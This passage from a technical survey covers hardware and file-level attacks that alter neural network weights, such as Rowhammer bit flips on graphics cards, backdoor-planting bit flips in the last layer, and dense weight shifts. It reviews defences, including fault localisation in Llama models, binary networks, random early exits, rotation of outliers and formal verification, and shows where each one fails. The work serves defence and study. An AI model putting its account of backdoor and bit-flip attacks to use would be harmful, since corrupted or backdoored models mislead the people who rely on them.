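The researchers told Nvidia about the attack in April 2026, and the company issued a security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, passed the advice on to its members. Nvidia recommends keeping error correction on but not relying on it alone. Owners should also switch on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and watch for corrected errors and unexpected resets. A driver update does not fully solve the problem.

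Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. But in *GPUThor*, the attack that used the triple error took over the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also doesn't protect weights stored on the card, since an attacker who controls the card's page tables can rewrite those weights without touching the host. Monitoring can give a warning, but the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable once it reaches a few thousand.

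In the researchers' tests, the attack caused no bit flips on cards with HBM, the type of memory in most data-centre cards, or on newer GDDR6 cards. The Next Web reports that the researchers see no complete fix for the vulnerable cards without new hardware. *GPUThor* suggests codes that correct several errors at once, memory that counts how often programs access each row, and integrity checks built into the memory.

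### Locating the damage in a language model

After an alarm, the simplest repair is to reload a clean copy of the weights. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) argue that this can be slow for very large models and that the stored copy may also have errors. Their method looks for the damaged part of a language model, with or without a clean copy for comparison.

A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds its result to a running list of numbers h:

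next h = h + α × F(h)

F is the block's calculation, and α is normally 1. When no clean copy is available, BitFlipScope changes α for one block at a time, to values between 0.6 and 1.4, and measures the loss on sample questions. Small adjustments to a healthy block change the loss little. When Karamat and colleagues adjusted a corrupted block, the loss rose sharply as α went up and fell as α went down.

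The method scores each block by adding up the sizes of these loss changes, and flags any block whose score is far above the median. It then sets that block's α to 0, which removes the block's contribution, and repeats the test until no block stands out. Repeating the test lets it find a second fault that the first one had hidden.

The researchers flipped one bit in each of four blocks of two Llama models, one block at a time. The method identified the right block in all eight cases. It also found both faults in tests on the smaller model with two damaged blocks, and flagged nothing in an undamaged copy. As few as 64 questions were enough to rank the blocks correctly. Removing the damaged block had these effects on the models' scores on the MMLU exam:

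| Model | Before the flip | After the flip | With the block removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

The repaired models remain 10 and 13 points worse than the originals, a large loss from one flipped bit, but the owner can use them while looking for a clean copy.

Given a clean copy of the model, the method runs both copies on the same text and finds the first block where their running lists differ by more than rounding noise. It then narrows the search to one half of that block, hashes the weight tables there, and compares individual weights only in tables whose hashes differ. For a 16-block model, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the corrupted table restored the original accuracy in every test. An owner with a trusted hash for each table could skip the comparison runs and hash the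 tables directly, although this means reading every weight in memory.

Karamat and colleagues tested only bit flips that wreck a model. If an attacker shifted the weights of every block slightly, no block would stand out. Backdoors like BadEdit's barely change the loss on ordinary questions, so adjusting α would reveal little. Removing blocks also cannot repair the flips in *TFL* and *BitHydra*, which change the scoring layer after the last block.

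## Making the network itself tolerate altered weights

Checksums and clean copies help only once a change to the weights has been detected. A defender can also harden the network in advance so that a changed weight does less harm. The harm depends on how far the weight moves, how large the numbers it multiplies are, and how much the network's output relies on the result. Most hardening methods mainly limit one of these factors, and nearly all target sparse attacks.

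### Weights that can only change sign

Storing weights in fewer bits does little by itself to make a network tolerate altered weights. In a 4-bit layer whose largest weight is 7 steps from zero, flipping a weight's top bit moves it by 8 steps, which is just as large a jump relative to the layer's weights as with 8 bits.

A binary network stores each weight as one bit, which represents +1 or −1 times a scale shared across the layer. Flipping the bit reverses the weight's sign but leaves its magnitude unchanged, so an attacker cannot use a flip to make a negligible weight dominant.

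He and colleagues proposed binary weights as a defence in 2020. In *RA-BNN*, Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021) also made the activations (the numbers that layers pass to each other) binary. Each layer then passes on only the sign of most of its sums, so an error in one of those sums has no effect unless it changes the sign. The researchers ran the progressive bit search on ResNet-20 until its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to chance.

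| Version of ResNet-20 | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed to reach chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit weights | 91.7% | 20 |
| 4-bit weights | 90.3% | 25 |
| Binary weights | 89.0% | 89 |
| Binary weights and activations | 82.3% | 1,080 |
| RA-BNN | 90.2% | 2,519 |

RA-BNN recovers the lost accuracy by making the binary network wider. Training starts at the normal width and learns an on/off switch for each possible extra channel along with the weights. Once the switches settle, RA-BNN removes the channels that are off and trains only the weights. The resulting ResNet-20 has about seven times as many weights as the plain binary one but uses 10% less memory than the 8-bit version.

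Larger networks withstood more flips. After 5,000 flips, a ResNet-18 built this way still classified 51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 37% of ImageNet images. An 8-bit ResNet-18 fell to 0.1% on ImageNet after 13 flips. But even before any attack, the protected network was less accurate on ImageNet, at 60.9% compared with 69.1% for the 8-bit one. The extra width does not always help. A variant of the attack that pushes every image into one class needed 529 flips on the plain binary ResNet-20 and only 226 on the wider one.

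Rakin and colleagues consider a network completely defended if it withstands 5,000 bit flips, because an earlier Rowhammer experiment took 95 hours to flip 91 bits, and at that rate 5,000 flips would take seven months. That estimate is out of date because GPUThor can cause tens of thousands of flips on one graphics card, although the attacker cannot choose where they fall. The estimate also never applied to an attacker who edits the model file.

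Binary weights also make some backdoor attacks easier. They require the owner to train the network from scratch, which Duan and colleagues count as a main drawback.

### Shielding the few weights that matter most

An owner who wants to keep the existing network can protect just the weights that do the most damage when altered. Galil and colleagues suggest finding them with their attack, Deep Neural Lesion. The owner then stores several copies of each weight's sign bit and takes a majority vote, or protects the sign bits with an error-correcting code. With three copies, an attacker has to flip two to reverse the sign.

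They tested the choice of weights against the progressive bit search. The table shows the average share of a network's accuracy that attacks of up to ten bit flips removed.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights shielded | About 1% of weights shielded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 59% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 39% | 1% |
| ViT-B/16 (image transformer) | 82% | 41% | 0.2% |
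| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44% |

For ResNet-18, 0.001% is only 100 weights. The result is encouraging because the search picks its targets by gradient and Deep Neural Lesion picks them mostly by size, yet their choices overlap enough for one to guard against the other. The choices overlap less on MobileNet-V2, which contradicts the paper's statement that shielding 1% of the weights stops the attack on every model.

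Protecting a short list of critical weights works only if the danger is concentrated in a few weights. This is true of sign bits, but much less so of exponent bits in floating-point models. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single randomly chosen weight in the early layers cut the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to 6%. A short list cannot protect against such flips, so the owner would have to guard the top exponent bit of every weight or store the weights as integers.

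### Answering from a random depth

Attacks that plant a backdoor, or make the network mislabel a chosen image, often flip bits in the last layer. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes it hard to predict whether an input will reach that layer. It attaches a small classifier to each of many hidden layers, so the network can produce an answer at many depths. For each input, it picks a few of these exits at random, usually three, and uses the answer from the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, such as 95%. If none passes, it uses the answer from the deepest of the chosen exits.

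If a network has 15 exits, counting its original output, and the program picks three for each input, the original last layer is among them for one input in five. Its output is used only if the other two exits have low confidence, so bits flipped in that layer have no effect on most inputs.

Choosing exits at random matters because fixed exits are used unevenly. When Wang and colleagues gave VGG16 fixed early exits, more than 75% of CIFAR-100 images left at three of them, so an attacker would know which part of the network to target. With random exits, the images spread almost evenly across the exits.

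Even with random exits, damage in an early layer can reach every exit after it. Aegis therefore trains the added classifiers to give the right label from both clean and damaged signals, without changing the original weights. To produce the damaged signals, the defender copies the network, repeatedly flips the copy's most sensitive bits, and records each hidden layer's output.

The tests covered two networks on four image sets and allowed 50 flips. The success rates below are the share of triggered images, or of chosen images for TA-LBF, that received the attacker's label.

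| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, with the attack adapted to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TBT (backdoor, last layer) | 64–100% | 10–36% | 27–58% |
| ProFlip (backdoor, any layer) | 77–99% | 16–34% | 26–44% |
| TA-LBF (chosen images, last layer) | 52–100% | 0.3–20% | 10–61% |

The adapted attacks use knowledge of the design to try to corrupt every exit at once. They still fail more than half the time, but a backdoor that works on a third of triggered images may be good enough for an attacker who can try again. Wang and colleagues say they aim to make attacks harder, not impossible. With 500 flips, even the unadapted ProFlip succeeded 58% of the time on VGG16 with CIFAR-100.

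Another version of ProFlip flipped bits only in the first three hidden layers. It succeeded on 23% to 52% of triggered images but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 28 points. An attacker planting a hidden backdoor would want to avoid that drop, but it would help an attacker who only wants the network to fail.

Aegis lowers accuracy by less than 2 points and does not require retraining the original network. It also cut average running time to between 46% and 59% of the original, because many images are classified early. The added classifiers increase the size of VGG16 only slightly, from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes, but triple the size of the small ResNet32.

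The even spread of exits depends on the data. Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested the defence independently in *An Empirical Study of Aegis* and found that exits were not evenly spread on simple images such as handwritten digits, probably because the early classifiers are confident about easy images. Accuracy on perturbed images and adversarial examples was also lower than that of the baselines. The published tests of the defence itself cover only bit flips.

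### Spreading out the outliers in language models

Language models are unusually vulnerable because a few of the numbers their weights multiply are far larger than the rest. An error in a weight changes the layer's output by the error times the number that the weight multiplies. In one layer of the small model OPT-125M, Liu and Chen found a channel whose values reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same bit flip therefore changes the output some 30 times more in that channel. They traced three single flips that each wrecked a language model, and all three were in channels whose values ranked in the top 0.3% of their layer by size.

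Their defence, Rotated Robustness, mixes the outliers with other channels. If x is the list of numbers entering a layer and W is its table of weights, then

x·W = (x·Q)·(Qᵀ·W)

for any rotation Q, because Q multiplied by its transpose Qᵀ gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The owner stores Qᵀ·W in place of W, and the program rotates each input by Q before using it.

With two channels, the rotation turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). An input of (6, 0.2) and weights of (0.05, 0.3) give an output of 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36. After rotation, the input is (4.38, 4.10), the weights are (0.247, −0.177), and the output is still 0.36. A flip that moves the first weight by 1.28 changes the output by 5.6 instead of 7.7.

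Each further round of mixing doubles the number of channels that share the outlier and divides its size in each by √2. A value of 6 spread over 4,096 channels adds only about 0.09 to each, and the same flip causes an error of about 0.12. This is not a strict limit, because the contributions of different channels can add up in one place.

Fully mixing every channel would slow the model down, so the method ranks channels by the largest value they reach on sample text and mixes the highest-ranked ones most. Much of the protection comes from this ranking. When the researchers assigned the same amount of mixing to channels at random, 100 flips ruined Llama-2-7B, while the ranked version barely changed.

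Rounding the rotated weights back to 8 bits changes the outputs, which rotation alone leaves exactly the same, but the effect seems to be small. Liu and Chen measured perplexity, which expresses how unsure a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 100 is like choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The unprotected Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.18 before any attack, and the rotated version had 5.20 even after 30 bit flips.

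#### How many flips it takes

Liu and Chen ran the progressive bit search separately on each protected version of eight language models, for up to 100 flips, and counted the flips needed to push perplexity above 100. For the three fatal flips, they also calculated how many bits an attacker who knows the defence would have to change to cause the same error in the protected model.

| Defence | Flips until perplexity passes 100 | Bits needed to recreate a fatal flip | Extra time per generated token |
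| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 to 18 | 1 | none |
| Forget and Rewire | at most 46 | 1 to 6 | 51% to 221% |
| RADAR | at most 100 | 2 | −1% to 131% |
| QuaRot | 40 to over 100 | 2,714 to 12,341 | 4% to 15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 79 to over 100 | 1,906 to 12,197 | 0.5% to 10% |

Six of the eight models with Rotated Robustness never passed 100. An attacker could look for a different error that needs fewer changes, so the thousands of bits in the third column are not a minimum for all attacks.

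QuaRot, a 2024 method for compressing language models, also rotates the numbers entering a layer, though it wasn't designed as a defence. It matched Rotated Robustness on five of the eight models, so most of the protection comes from rotation itself. Rotated Robustness did better on the three smallest models. It slowed prompt reading by 5% to 14%, compared with 14% to 68% for QuaRot, and its extra data takes up less than 0.6% of the model's size.

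Forget and Rewire, which Nazari and colleagues published in 2024, also spreads importance around. It reassigns connections from "dead" neurons, which contribute almost nothing, to share the work of the most critical connections. In these tests it split the work of 0.05% of the connections five ways. It raised the number of flips needed on six of the eight models, but an attacker who knew the new wiring could recreate a fatal flip with at most six bit changes. The delays in the table come from Liu and Chen's own version of the method for a large graphics card. Nazari and colleagues had tested the method on much smaller models and said it needed further optimisation for large ones.

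Rotation also protects against accidental bit flips. In 1,000 trials, Liu and Chen flipped each weight bit of Qwen2.5-7B with a probability of 0.03%, or about 15.7 million flips per trial. The unprotected model's perplexity exceeded 100 in 3.4% of the trials, while the rotated model's never exceeded 8.5.

All these tests assume that an attacker can change only the 8-bit weights of the main layers. Rotating the weights does not protect the scales, the normalisation layers or the lists that define the rotation, so the owner still needs to check these shorter lists.

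### Training against the worst small change

Continuous attacks call for a different kind of hardening, since every weight may move and no single one matters much. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, build the attack into training. Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the loss L small. Theirs looks for weights whose loss stays small after the worst allowed change a:

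minimise over w: the average over training batches of [ the maximum over a in S of L(w + a) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that move no weight by more than ε. The continuous attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it in K small steps. Take the settings that worked best for a German–English translation model, K = 2 and ε = 0.0006. The first step moves every weight by 0.00045 in the direction that raises the loss. The second step recomputes the gradient at the new point, moves every weight by another 0.00045, and cuts back any total change above 0.0006. Training then adjusts the original weights to lower

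[ L(w) + L(w + a₁) + L(w + a₂) ] / 3

where a₁ and a₂ are the total changes after each step. The changes themselves are temporary. With K = 2, each update needs three gradient computations instead of one, and the method leaves the defence off early in training because it can disrupt learning.

#### Why this favours flat minima

A trained network sits at a low point of the loss surface, which can be narrow or wide. Suppose a narrow minimum B has a loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 40, while a wide minimum A has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 2. Moving one weight by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × curvature × 0.01, which takes B to 0.25 and A only to 0.11. Ordinary training favors B because it minimizes the loss at the unaltered weights, but training against the worst change favors A because it minimizes the loss after the change.

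Researchers were already interested in flat minima because networks there often do better on new data. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method introduced to improve performance on new data, uses almost the same objective with a single step and an L2 limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, including a bowl-shaped loss near the trained weights, the error on new data is at most the training error plus the rise in loss that a small weight change can cause, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Flatness measured this way depends on how the layers are scaled, as Dinh and colleagues showed, so a flat-looking minimum is good evidence of robustness only for the particular weights the owner stores.

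#### What it achieved

| Network and score | Change to the weights | Ordinary training | Training with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 accuracy | none | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| | worst change, up to 0.00002 each | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| | worst change, up to 0.00005 each | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| | random change, up to 0.01 each | 17.1% | 93.0% |
| English–Vietnamese translation, quality score | none | 30.6 | 31.1 |
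| | worst change, up to 0.0005 each | 6.7 | 28.6 |

The translation model gained a lot, and the image classifier gained much less. The classifier resisted shifts of 0.00002 but lost most of the benefit at 0.00005. The large gain against random noise is weak evidence of protection against attacks.

The multi-step method was not clearly more robust than the single-step ones. On another image test, a related method, adversarial weight perturbation, scored 67.0 after an attack, compared with 64.8 for the multi-step method and 43.6 with no defence. The multi-step method had higher ordinary accuracy and held up better when its weights were rounded. With 4-bit weights, its CIFAR-10 classifier kept about 92% accuracy, against 88% to 90% for the two rival methods and 84% for ordinary training.

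The defence does not protect against bit flips. Flipping the top bit in the earlier examples shifts a weight by 1.28, about 2,000 times the limit used in training the translation model. When Zhang and colleagues let an attack change only 100 weights by up to 0.0005 each, accuracy fell to 21.7% for the defended ResNet-101 and 12.8% for the ordinary one.

### What a proof can cover

Evidence that hardening works comes from testing particular attacks. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead presents BFAVerifier, a tool for proving that no bit flip of a given kind can succeed. It takes a quantised network, a region of inputs (such as every image within a small distance of a given one) and a limit on the attacker, and checks whether any permitted flip can change the label anywhere in the region. By default the attacker may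 alter one weight or bias.

Their small example has 4-bit weights with a scale of 1/7. One weight in the last layer is the integer −1, stored as 1111. Flipping one bit gives 7, −5, −3 or −2, so the weight changes from −0.14 to 1, −0.71, −0.43 or −0.29. For the example's input, the first label scores 0 and the second label's score equals this weight, so the network picks the first label. Three of the flips keep the second score below 0, but flipping the sign bit raises it to 1 and changes the answer, so this network is not safe.

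Running the network once for every flip would be slow and would cover only one input at a time. BFAVerifier instead treats the attacked weight as an unknown number within a range and computes the range that every later value could take. If the correct label's score stays highest throughout, the flips are proven harmless. A wide range such as −0.71 to 1 gives a loose answer because it includes many values that no flip can produce, so the tool splits the range into parts and checks them separately. If the result is still inconclusive, the tool rewrites the question as an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, which a standard solver can settle exactly, given enough time.

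This method was up to 30 times faster than checking each altered network in turn, and it proved most of the ordinary networks in the benchmark safe against an attacker who could flip one to four bits. Those networks classified handwritten digits or gave collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. They had 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4- to 8-bit weights, and were far smaller than the image classifiers and language models in the other tests.

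The guarantee also differs from the minimal-perturbation bound described earlier, which limits the total size of a change but covers only one input at a time. BFAVerifier covers a whole region of inputs and allows a flip of any size, but only in very few weights. Extending it to more weights is hard because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A network with 100,000 8-bit weights has 800,000 possible single flips and about 320 billion pairs. The default is one altered parameter, on the grounds that Rowhammer attacks rarely manage more, but ROBBIN flipped at least 70 bits in ResNet-20, so a proof about one weight would not have covered it.

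## Why protection against one kind of attack can fail against another

A defence usually reduces the harm from one kind of weight change. How much it helps against other kinds depends on which weights the network is most sensitive to, as the first-order estimate shows for two groups of weights.

### Ten sensitive weights and a million minor ones

Suppose ten weights in a network have a gradient of 1 and another million have a gradient of 0.0001. A sparse attacker can change any ten weights by 1 each, and a continuous attacker can change every weight by 0.001. Both know the gradients and push each weight they change in the harmful direction.

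The sparse attacker picks the ten sensitive weights and raises the loss by 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. The continuous attacker raises it by

(10 × 1 × 0.001) + (1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001) = 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11

Nearly all of the continuous attacker's 0.11 of damage comes from the minor weights. If the owner makes the ten sensitive weights impossible to change, the sparse attacker can only change ten minor ones, and its damage falls from 10 to 0.001. The continuous attacker still does 0.10 of damage. A defence that instead cut the gradients of the minor weights to a tenth would reduce the continuous attacker's damage to about 0.02 but leave the sparse attacker's at 10.

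| Defence | Rise in loss, ten weights changed by 1 | Rise in loss, every weight moved by 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0.11 |
| Ten sensitive weights shielded | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Minor gradients cut to a tenth | 10 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A structured attack also gets past the shield. If the minor weights form 1,000 channels of 1,000 weights each, changing every weight in five channels by 1 raises the loss by 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5, which is 500 times the increase the sparse attacker can now cause.

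Sun and colleagues give the general rule. If an attacker may change n weights by up to ε each, then

largest rise in loss ≈ ε × (sum of the n largest absolute gradients)

A sparse attack has a small n and a large ε, while in a continuous attack n is the total number of weights. For a channel attack, the sum runs over the channels with the largest totals. A defence can shrink the sum for one kind of attack and leave the sums for the others almost unchanged.

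The example's attack budgets are arbitrary, and with shifts of 0.1 the continuous attack would raise the loss by 11, more than the sparse one does. The first-order estimate is also unreliable for a jump of 1 and for moving a million weights together, as explained earlier. Real gradients vary smoothly, whereas the example splits them into two groups. The loss on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of an attack meant to plant a backdoor.

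Sun and colleagues made both kinds of gradient-chosen change to the same networks, which checks the main point on real weights.

| Network and normal score | Every weight by 0.001 | Every weight by 0.01 | 100 weights by 0.1 | 100 weights by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet (72.5%) | 22.2% | 0.1% | 67.5% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 (94.3%) | 36.1% | 10.0% | no change | no change |
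| Sentence parser (87.3%) | 80.6% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 0% |

A network's resistance to one kind of weight change is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Shifting every weight by 0.001 severely damaged both image classifiers, but changing 100 weights by 1 destroyed the ImageNet classifier and had no measurable effect on the CIFAR-10 one, which has the same basic design. The parser lost 7 points when every weight shifted by 0.001 and 76 points when 100 weights changed by 0.1.

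Sun and colleagues also trained networks to withstand the worst-case small change to their weights. After a change with an L2 norm of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 classifier was 87.9% accurate, compared with 71.4% with ordinary training. Their main results for this defence cover only L2 changes spread over all the weights, so they do not show whether it would make the 100-weight attack on the ImageNet classifier harder.

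### What each defence takes for granted

Every defence described so far relies on an assumption about the attacker. The last column of the table below comes from reasoning about how each defence works, not from experiments.

| Defence | Assumption | What would break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shielding a short list of weights | A few weights carry most of the danger | A small shift in all the others |
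| RADAR checksums | The damage comes from flipped top bits | Small shifts, after which the repair zeroes many groups of weights |
| Decoy neurons | The attacker ranks weights by gradient | Edits chosen by size or by channel |
| Error-correcting memory | Errors are few and scattered | Changes to every weight |
| Binary weights | Harm comes from one weight growing large | Many sign flips in the same channel |
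| Aegis | Most inputs can exit away from the damage | Changes to an early channel or to every layer |
| Rotated Robustness | The error starts in a few weights | Changes already spread over all weights |
| Training against small shifts | No weight moves far | One large jump |

Their designers tested most of these defences only against bit flips. Training against small shifts is a partial exception, because its designers also tested it against changes to just 100 weights, which still did severe damage.

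Error-correcting memory fails when an attack changes more bits in a word than the code can correct. A standard code corrects one bit per 64-bit word, but that word holds eight 8-bit weights, and moving each by one step changes at least eight bits. Even accidental errors can exceed this limit. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* that if each bit fails with a probability of 1%, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors.

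Binary weights stop a single bit flip from making a minor weight dominant, but an attacker can still reverse every sign in a channel. This turns the channel's output y into −y, so later layers receive the negated feature. In the largest channels of ResNet32, this takes 576 flips. One-bit weights cannot be shifted by small continuous amounts, so an attacker relying on such shifts would have to target the scales or any layers that keep higher precision.

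Aegis loses its advantage when an attack damages an early layer. Suppose a network has 15 exits, the defence picks three at random for each input, and the attacker changes a channel in the third layer. Only the first two exits avoid the damage, so all three chosen exits are affected for 63% of inputs. A continuous attack changes every layer and can also change the added classifiers, which leaves no clean exit. Aegis trains its classifiers on signals damaged by simulated bit flips, but it is unclear how far that training carries over to other kinds of attack.

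Rotation might make a continuous attack slightly stronger. It preserves the gradient's L2 norm, so an L2-limited attack does the same harm, to first order, with or without it. The harm from an L∞-limited attack depends on the sum of absolute gradients, which rotation can increase. In the earlier two-channel example, rotation turned the input (6, 0.2) into (4.38, 4.10). Each weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the sum grows by 37%, the ratio of 8.48 to 6.2, and shifting every weight by the same amount does 37% more harm. The effect could be smaller if rotation also narrows the range of the weights and the attacker's limit shrinks with it. Liu and Chen attacked their rotated models only with bit flips, so this remains untested.

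#### Failures within one kind of attack

A defence against bit flips can fail when the attacker still flips bits but has a different goal. Binary weights are the clearest example, because their designers meant them to prevent a collapse in accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested TA-LBF, which makes a network mislabel chosen images, on VGG16 with four image sets. It succeeded on 52% to 81% of the images against unprotected networks, 98% to 100% against networks with binary weights, and 91% to 100% against RA-BNN. Against the TBT backdoor, binary weights did worse than no defence in five of eight cases. Rakin and colleagues had already found a smaller loss of protection. Their ResNet-20 needed 125 times as many flips as the 8-bit version to collapse, but only 37 times as many when the attack pushed images towards a chosen class.

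#### Altered images and altered weights

Training a network to resist altered images does not protect it against altered weights either. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that networks trained to resist altered inputs were at least as vulnerable to weight changes as ordinary networks.

Protection against attacks on weights can also fail against altered inputs. In a student project, Saragih and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits by shifting each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. At one attack strength, a plain ResNet32 kept 73.8% accuracy, while the same network with Aegis kept 37.0%. When they trained Aegis's added classifiers on ordinary distortions such as blur and rotation instead of simulated bit flips, accuracy was 86.9%. These classifiers also resisted the ProFlip backdoor better in all four comparisons.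 Most of the gaps were small and the task was easy, but the result suggests that broad training can sometimes protect against attacks not simulated during training.

### Earlier defences under all three attacks

Duan and colleagues compared binary weights, RA-BNN and Aegis with unprotected networks under each kind of attack. They used ResNet32 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image set. The sparse attack was ProFlip with 25 to 100 flips, and the other two were the channel attack and the APA described earlier. They report the results in charts, without exact percentages.

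Aegis had the lowest attack success rate against bit flips, slightly below ParDef's, while binary weights and RA-BNN helped only modestly. Under channel attacks, the earlier defences often failed to limit the damage as the number of channels grew, and in several cases a defended network did worse than the unprotected one. Duan and colleagues attribute this to aggressive quantisation, which suggests that the binary networks were the ones that did worse. Against dense shifts, binary weights and RA-BNN helped somewhat. Aegis was competitive in some cases but less stable, and it did worse than the binary networks on several benchmarks.

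These results mostly fit the reasoning above, but the quality of the baselines is in doubt. Wang and colleagues had already measured the same three defences on the same networks and image sets, and the two papers report very different drops in ordinary accuracy for each defence.

| Network and images | Binary, Wang | Binary, Duan | RA-BNN, Wang | RA-BNN, Duan | Aegis, Wang | Aegis, Duan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
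| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 17.2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 24.7 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet | 11.2 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 17.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| VGG16, Tiny-ImageNet | 4.2 | 12.3 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

Duan and colleagues found the larger accuracy loss in 17 of the 18 comparisons, although the unprotected networks in the two papers started within a point of each other. The largest gap is for Aegis on ResNet32 and CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 17.2 points in their version and 1.26 in the original. They ran the official code and present the result as a baseline reproduced under a common protocol, but they do not explain the gap. Aegis leaves the original weights unchanged and normally answers early only when it is confident,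 so a 17-point loss suggests poorly trained classifiers or badly chosen settings. Neither paper is a neutral source for these comparisons, since each found that its own defence lost the least accuracy.

A poorly trained network has smaller margins, so smaller weight changes can flip its answers. Aegis resisted bit flips better than the other defences even when poorly trained, so that finding looks solid. Its instability under dense shifts may come more from the reproduction than from its design.

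The success rate that Duan and colleagues report also leaves out images that the defended network already got wrong, so it doesn't reflect that network's lower starting accuracy. Their Aegis network starts at 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an attack that succeeds on 20% of the images it classified correctly leaves it at 60.5%. An unprotected network that starts at 92.9% ends up at almost the same accuracy after an attack with a 35% success rate.

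### Ways to cover every kind of attack

#### Authenticating every byte

A signature check catches all three kinds of attack, as explained earlier, and costs no accuracy.

The drawback is that any change stops the model from loading, even one flipped low-order bit that might have no visible effect on accuracy. An attacker who only wants an outage can therefore corrupt a single byte, and the model stays down until the owner fetches a clean copy.

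#### Training against several budgets at once

Training could instead prepare a network for the worst change within any of several budgets. Researchers have tried this much more often with altered images than with altered weights, and the results are discouraging.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a single model sometimes cannot resist two different kinds of change. Their example is structured like the one with ten sensitive weights and a million minor ones. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label (+1 or −1), and many weak features that are slightly correlated with it. With 10,000 weak features, each might average 0.02 in the direction of the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum then averages 200 in that direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is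 correct about 98% of the time.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature is safe from an attacker who may move every number by 0.04, but an attacker who may change the numbers by a total of 2 can reverse that feature. A total change of 2 barely affects a classifier that relies on the sum, but moving every number by 0.04 shifts the sum by 400 and reverses its sign. According to the theorem, no classifier can do better on average across the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer. Weights are easier to defend in one way, because an owner can put critical weights in protected memory but cannot do that with an attacker's image.

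On real images the conflict is milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained models either on the strongest attack for each image ("max") or on all of the attacks ("avg"). On CIFAR-10, the max model classified 61.1% of images correctly when the attacker could choose between an L∞ limit and an L1 limit, which caps the total change. Models trained against only one kind of attack reached 71.0% for L∞ and 66.2% for L1, so a single model could be expected to reach at most 66.2% against both.

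*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improved the training by combining all the limits in one attack. At each step, the method computes a candidate change for each limit and applies the one that raises the loss most. The percentages below are CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, with different attack budgets from those of Tramèr and Boneh.

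| Training | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack | Worst of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Combined steps | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The model trained only on L∞ changes appears robust against L∞ attacks but not against L1 attacks. The combined method scored less than three points lower against L∞ attacks and tripled the worst-case score. It was also easier to tune than the max and avg methods, which were sensitive to their settings.

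Both papers also found that training can make a model seem more robust than it is. On handwritten digits, models trained on several attacks learned to flatten the gradients that these attacks follow, a problem called gradient masking. Attacks that need no gradients still succeeded, and Tramèr and Boneh's model kept only about half its accuracy. A weight defence that makes gradients harder to follow could seem stronger than it is for the same reason.

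Applying adversarial training to weights adds another problem. Training against image attacks alternates between changing the image and changing the weights, but when the attacker alters weights, both steps change the weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) avoids this by replacing the attack step with a mathematical bound on the worst damage.

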